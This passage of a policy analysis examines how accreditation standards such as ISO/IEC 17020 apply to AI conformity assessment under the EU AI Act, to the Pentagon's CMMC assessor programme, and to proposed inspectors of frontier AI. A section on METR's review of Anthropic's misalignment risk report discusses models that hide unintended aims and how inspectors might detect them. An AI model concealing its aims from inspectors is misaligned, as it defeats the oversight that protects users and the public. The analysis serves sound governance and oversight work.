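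They found that 17065 applied to most of the procedures and 17020 to three: Module A2 for pressure equipment, Module A1 for recreational craft, and the final inspection of lifts. They argue that none of the three causes a problem. In their view, Modules A1 and A2 don't require a third party, so products that can use them are not high-risk under the AI Act. They write that the lift inspection can only follow Module H1, in which a body accredited under 17065 has already assessed the quality system.

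The count is too low, at least according to the May 2026 list. European Accreditation also assigns 17020 to Module C1 for recreational craft, with the unanimous support of its experts. The notified body's work under that module mostly concerns exhaust emissions from engines. The list also has two more entries for pressure equipment, one for approving welding and other permanent joining procedures and one for user inspectorates. These additions matter little for AI. Module C1 follows a type examination by a body accredited under 17065, and a joining procedure is not an AI system. A user inspectorate belongs to a company that uses the equipment, so it would struggle to meet Article 31 if the equipment contained high-risk AI.

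Jacobs and colleagues' reasons for dismissing their three cases are weaker than the conclusion. Module A1 normally lets a manufacturer use its own accredited in-house body instead of a third party, but according to a note under their table, the Recreational Craft Directive excludes this option, so for one class of boat every route in the table involves a notified body. An AI collision-avoidance system used as a safety component in such a boat could be high-risk, and the manufacturer could choose a body accredited under 17020. For Module A2, European Accreditation specifies a Type A body, which also suggests an outside inspector.

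Their table also contradicts their account of lifts. It pairs the final inspection with Module B as well as with H1. With Module B, one notified body examines the type and an inspection body checks the finished lift, but neither procedure requires an audit of the installer's quality system.

Jacobs and colleagues' main argument is that a one-time inspection of a learning or opaque AI system is "inconclusive". A system that keeps learning may get worse after the inspection, for instance by becoming more biased as it learns from its own skewed results. An opaque system may behave in ways that nobody could predict from examining it. They conclude that an assessor must also look at how the company monitors its system and handles unexpected behaviour, and must return to check whether the company follows its own procedures. Modules B, C, F and G do not require this kind of audit.

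The argument is convincing against a single inspection, but less so against inspection bodies, which can return. Lift inspectors return regularly because ropes and brakes wear. An inspector could also return to a learning system, and might notice that its error rate had risen for one group of people. Repeat visits would help less with an opaque system, since its behaviour in untested situations could remain unknown. The developer's monitoring then matters more, although auditing that monitoring doesn't make the system predictable either.

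The AI Act partly accounts for changes to a system after its assessment. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, so the notified body has to assess those changes before they happen.

### The rules in December 2026

The EU has since dealt with much of this objection. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including biometric systems, to 2 December 2027, and for those in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

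It also rewrote Article 43(3), which covers AI in products. The original version applied Annex VII's checks on technical documentation but not its audit of the quality management system. The Commission's proposal would have added the audit and removed the documentation checks. Jacobs and colleagues warned that, under the proposal, a notified body using Module H might audit the company without assessing its AI system. The final text requires both the audit and the documentation checks, along with continuing surveillance of the quality system.

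This makes accreditation to 17020 alone even less adequate. The boat inspector and the two bodies assessing the lift now have to ensure that someone competent audits the provider's quality system for AI. European Accreditation published its list two months before the final text, and the entries for these procedures add no requirement for such an audit.

Manufacturers can still avoid a notified body if a product law lets them rely on harmonised standards instead and they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Machinery is now largely outside the Act's system because the European Union moved it to the list of products governed by sectoral law. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

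Notified bodies already designated under the remaining product laws may assess high-risk AI for now, if the authorities have checked their independence and competence against the relevant parts of Article 31. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The product rules apply six months later, so the interim arrangement will mainly help companies that want an early assessment.

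A list of codes now defines the scope of each designation. One set of codes identifies the product law or type of biometric system, and another identifies the technology, such as image processing or generative AI. Agentic AI, meaning systems that act with some autonomy, comes under "emerging" technologies. So a body competent to assess a camera system can't assume that its designation covers a chatbot.

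Designation of conformity assessment bodies has been slow, and the European Commission cited the delays when it proposed the Omnibus in 2025. The final regulation also states that national conformity assessment frameworks are late, but it doesn't give the number of bodies designated. The current number is in NANDO, the Commission's public database, which lists notified bodies under each product law. The Commission also plans guidelines on the competences these bodies need and how to designate them.

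Since April 2023, national accreditors have had to follow the preferred standards, and European Accreditation allows an exception only if the national authority requires another standard. Jacobs and colleagues call the preferences "not legally binding", which is consistent with this rule because the accreditors bound themselves and left the authorities free to choose. The article reports no such choice for Annex VII by the EU or any member state, so the default is ISO/IEC 17065.

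The Omnibus also makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for third-party assessment of certain high-risk systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and can withdraw the task from a body that does it badly. For these systems, the provider loses its usual choice of notified body but still pays the body directly.

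## Could ISO/IEC 17020 support independent inspectors of advanced AI?

ISO/IEC 17020 could help to show whether AI inspectors are competent and impartial, but it can't supply the agreed requirements, proven methods and right to see the evidence that they lack most. The closest large precedent is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a US defence programme whose private assessors must meet the standard. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the phase that would have made their assessments a condition of many defence contracts.

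### The Pentagon's cybersecurity assessors

When the US Department of Defense shares sensitive but unclassified information with contractors, they must protect it by meeting 110 security requirements published by NIST, the US standards agency. According to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the Department had mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they complied and had checked only some of them. In 2019, its Inspector General found that contractors did not comply consistently, and Congress ordered a better system.

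CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, contractors assess themselves every year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers all 110 requirements, and contractors with defence-related information need an outside assessment every three years from a private firm that they choose and hire. Level 3 adds 24 more requirements, which government assessors check.

Section 170.9 of Title 32 of the federal regulations, in eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, requires these firms to comply with ISO/IEC 17020:2012 within 27 months of being authorised. It also specifies details that the standard leaves open. Each team needs at least two certified assessors, and a third, who is not on the team, reviews its work. The firm must keep its records for six years and pass a Level 2 assessment of its own systems, which the Department's assessment centre carries out.

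A firm can therefore certify contractors for more than two years before it has to meet the standard. By contrast, A2LA requires a firm to hold accreditation as a cybersecurity inspection body for at least a year before FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, will consider it as an assessor. The designers of an AI scheme would also have to choose between getting inspectors to work early and checking them first.

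CMMC's independence rules are looser than those for Type A inspection bodies. Under section 170.8 (eCFR, *Accreditation Body*), people may not assess an organisation that they helped to prepare as consultants within the previous three years. They can apparently advise one contractor and assess another, whereas ILAC's reading of Type A rules out consultancy on the whole category of items that a body inspects.

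Section 170.8 also allows only one accreditation body at a time, currently a nonprofit called The Cyber AB. It has to meet ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors. According to its undated page *General Accreditation*, it was still seeking recognition under that standard. Until it is recognised, it can authorise assessment firms but not accredit them. The regulations on eCFR also name the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, so the Department will have to amend them before accreditations to that edition lapse in 2029.

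### What the Inspector General found

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined 11 of the 48 firms that The Cyber AB had authorised by September 2023. Two had no signed agreement and code of conduct on file, and four had quality control leads whose certification nobody had verified. For all 11, The Cyber AB had not properly checked that the firm had both a certified assessor and a certified quality lead. If a firm said these people were on its staff, The Cyber AB asked for their business email addresses and accepted any that matched the firm's usual format, so a former employee whose account was still open would have passed.

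The auditors also watched the Department's own assessors examine three candidate firms, and disagreed with them about two. Both disagreements concerned the requirement to disable inactive accounts after a defined period. One firm had only two employees and had not defined a period, but the assessors decided that it met the requirement's intent. The other had a procedure for user accounts but not for shared accounts. The auditors concluded that both should have failed. The assessors' agency conceded the first case but disputed the second, because the firm's cloud system did not allow shared accounts.

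So trained people applied a written requirement to the same evidence and reached opposite verdicts, and one such verdict was enough to decide the whole assessment. AI inspectors would often have to apply much vaguer requirements.

The audit is weaker evidence about ISO/IEC 17020 itself, because the sample was small and not statistical, and the firms had been authorised before the deadline for meeting the standard. The initial check on the inspectors is what failed. The Department planned to rely on The Cyber AB's future compliance with ISO/IEC 17011 instead of checking the authorisations itself, which was hardly reassuring. The Inspector General did not accept this plan, and five of the audit's ten recommendations were unresolved when the audit was published.

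### Too few assessors

*Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. In its 2024 rule, the Department estimated that about 76,600 of its roughly 200,000 suppliers would need an outside assessment. With a three-year cycle, that comes to roughly 25,500 assessments a year, or 277 for each of the 92 firms.

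Assessment capacity was growing. By August 2026 there were over 110 firms and 1,100 assessors, according to The Cyber AB's *Press Releases*, and about 2,000 contractors had obtained certificates since early 2025. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028. GAO found that the Department had not documented what it would do if there were too few assessors. Officials said that a shortage was outside their control and that they could waive the requirement, which would leave contractors unchecked.

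On 13 July 2026 the Department suspended the second phase of the programme. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026), this phase would have required contractors to pass an outside Level 2 assessment to win contracts, starting on 10 November. The War Department (2026) mainly cited the cost to small businesses, but its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also said that there were too few assessors to meet the deadline. For now the Department relies on self-assessments and some government-led assessments.

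A task force is reviewing the whole programme. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that, in September, Davies said the task force had received over 1,100 responses, more than half of which favoured the pause and some reform. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

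The Cyber AB argues that nothing can replace outside verification. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but it also admits that when it had to meet the same 110 requirements, its self-assessments were less rigorous than the later practice run and government assessment. It adds that IT staff who report a failing to their managers may be reporting their own poor performance. A safety team at an AI company could face the same difficulty.

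The suspension is also a warning to anyone planning a market for AI inspection. Firms paid for training, background checks and secure systems because the government had promised them customers. The Cyber AB says these firms could not survive another long wait for new rules.

### Section 1513

Congress has told the Department to extend this approach to AI. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 calls for a security framework for the AI systems the Department acquires, covering risks such as theft, tampering and compromised suppliers. The Department is to add it to existing frameworks, including CMMC, and write it into its contracting rules.

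Congress asked for a progress report by 16 June 2026. Four weeks after that deadline, the Department suspended the part of CMMC that uses outside assessors, so it is unclear whether private inspectors would check the AI requirements.

Even if they did, section 1513 is about protecting AI systems, not about whether they behave well. An assessor could find that a company guards its model's weights (the numbers that training produces) carefully, yet learn nothing about whether the model deceives its users.

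### Proposals for AI inspectors

Other proposals do cover how AI systems behave. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments should license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, and the private regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them. Fathom, an American nonprofit, promotes a related plan for "independent verification organizations".

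California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed a version of this. The state's attorney general would designate the private bodies, and each would write its own plan for keeping risks acceptable and certify developers' models under it. A developer sued for injury or property damage could use the certificate in its defence. That would give developers a reason to open their systems to inspection, since a body could refuse to certify a model it had not been able to examine.

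ISO/IEC 17020 would fit only part of this proposal. An accreditor could check whether the body had competent staff and followed its own methods. But the standard allows inspection against in-house requirements, as NVIDIA's lab shows, so the accreditor would have little basis for judging whether the body's plan was strict enough. That matters because developers would choose and pay the bodies, and a lenient one might attract more customers. The attorney general would have to judge the plans, which requires much of the expertise the state hoped to find in the private sector.

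Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed something closer to a financial audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Auditors would use secure access to non-public information to check a company's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal has four assurance levels, ranging from a short audit with limited access to one with continuous access, in which the auditor should be able to detect deliberate deception by the company.

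These levels would be a useful addition to ISO/IEC 17020, whose independence types classify inspectors by their relationship to the item inspected but don't indicate how much they saw. A body that had read only a company's public documents could still be Type A.

The British government was more cautious in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It considered having UKAS accredit assurance firms, but decided that the standards for AI were not mature enough and that it was better to start by certifying or registering individual professionals. It planned a consortium to work on a code of ethics, the skills assessors need and the information companies should give them. Clients would still buy assurance in an ordinary market.

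The British order seems sensible for inspections of a model's general safety but is less convincing for narrower work. ANAB could accredit NVIDIA's lab because the lab had published standards and safety manuals to inspect against, and an accreditor could likewise accredit bodies that inspect, for example, how a company protects its model weights.

### METR's review as an inspection

A recent example shows how much would have to change for an inspection of a frontier model to meet the standard. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models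 were not capable enough. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Suppose METR had done the same work as an accredited inspection body.

An inspection body would first need requirements to inspect against. "Low risk" has no agreed threshold, so inspectors would have to rely on judgement. Lift examiners do too, but they can draw on long experience of how lifts fail. Nobody has comparable experience of catastrophes caused by AI models.

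An inspection scheme could start with narrower questions, such as whether the company monitors as much of its models' activity as it claims. It could also require only a description, without a verdict. Such inspections would be useful, provided nobody mistook confirmed facts for a finding that the model was safe. The overall judgement of risk could remain a separate expert opinion, which is roughly what METR gave.

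METR was not confident that the risk report's methods would detect a higher level of risk. That would be a serious problem for an accredited body, because clause 7.2 requires it to validate non-standard methods. Inspectors can easily test a rope gauge on a rope of known thickness. The nearest equivalent for misalignment is to train a model to hide a particular aim and see whether the inspectors can find it. Success would be encouraging, but an aim that emerged by accident might be harder to find than one researchers planted.

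An accreditor could respond by limiting the scope of accreditation to what the methods have detected in such trials. This would rule out the most important verdicts for now, but it would at least stop inspectors from selling them.

**Access.** Anthropic gave METR examples that it withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An inspector who had seen only the public version would probably have rated the monitoring too highly.

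ISO/IEC 17020 gives an inspection body no power to demand such evidence. The body can refuse a job it can't do properly, but that doesn't help much if the developer is willing to go without an inspection. The power has to come from a law, as with notified bodies under the EU AI Act, or from a customer. CMMC was designed to use customer power, by making contractors that refused an outside assessment ineligible for certain contracts. Governments that buy AI could impose the same condition, though it would have little effect on a company that didn't need their business.

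METR published its criticism but left out the sensitive examples. Under ISO/IEC 17020's confidentiality rule, a developer could normally publish a good result and withhold a bad one.

CMMC sends reports to a Department database that only authorised users can open, so the purchaser learns the result but the public does not. For advanced AI, where many of the people at risk are not customers, a scheme could require the inspector to publish its verdict and main reasons and send the confidential evidence to a regulator. ISO/IEC 17020 permits this if a law or the contract provides for it. The developer has to agree before the inspection, when neither side knows the result.

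### Models that change after inspection

Davies criticised CMMC for relying on "point-in-time" checks of systems that change constantly. According to The Cyber AB, a contractor that makes a significant change to a certified network must pay for another complete assessment, even before the three years are up. This discourages contractors from making improvements, including to security.

The problem would be worse for AI developers, who often change their models and safeguards several times a year. Requiring a full inspection after every change might lead a developer to delay fixing a fault, but if no change required one, the certificate would soon describe a model no longer in use.

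The Cyber AB suggests "delta" assessments, which examine only what has changed, along with continuous monitoring. This should work reasonably well for the systems around a model, such as access controls or a filter that blocks dangerous requests. It is riskier for the model itself. An engineer can usually trace which parts of a network a new server affects, but retraining a model to write better code may also change how it answers medical questions. After retraining, an inspector would do better to repeat all the behavioural tests and use delta assessments only for other changes. ISO/IEC 17020 allows either approach, but the scheme would have to define which changes trigger which checks.

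### Who would do the inspecting

A shortage of AI inspectors would have a different cause from a shortage of CMMC assessors. CMMC needed thousands of assessors because tens of thousands of contractors had to pass. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so a few well-staffed inspection bodies might be enough. But many of the people who understand these models well work, or used to work, for the companies that make them. Clause 6.1 lets a body train its own inspectors under a mentor, but the body would still need to find mentors.

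Hiring inspectors from AI developers is probably unavoidable. CMMC's three-year bar on assessing former consulting clients could be a starting point for a rule on inspecting former employers, but after three years the inspector's knowledge of AI would be going out of date. A shorter bar, with a second inspector reviewing the work, might be a better compromise.

AI could also do some of the inspection work. The Cyber AB wants CMMC to explore this, but says that under the 2026 edition people must still make the final judgement and take responsibility for it. A further difficulty in inspecting AI is that the best tool for examining a model may be another model from the same developer or a competitor. Clause 6.2.9 would require the inspection body to establish that the tool was suitable. The body would therefore need evidence that the tool did not share the faults it was meant to detect or favour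 its maker's products.
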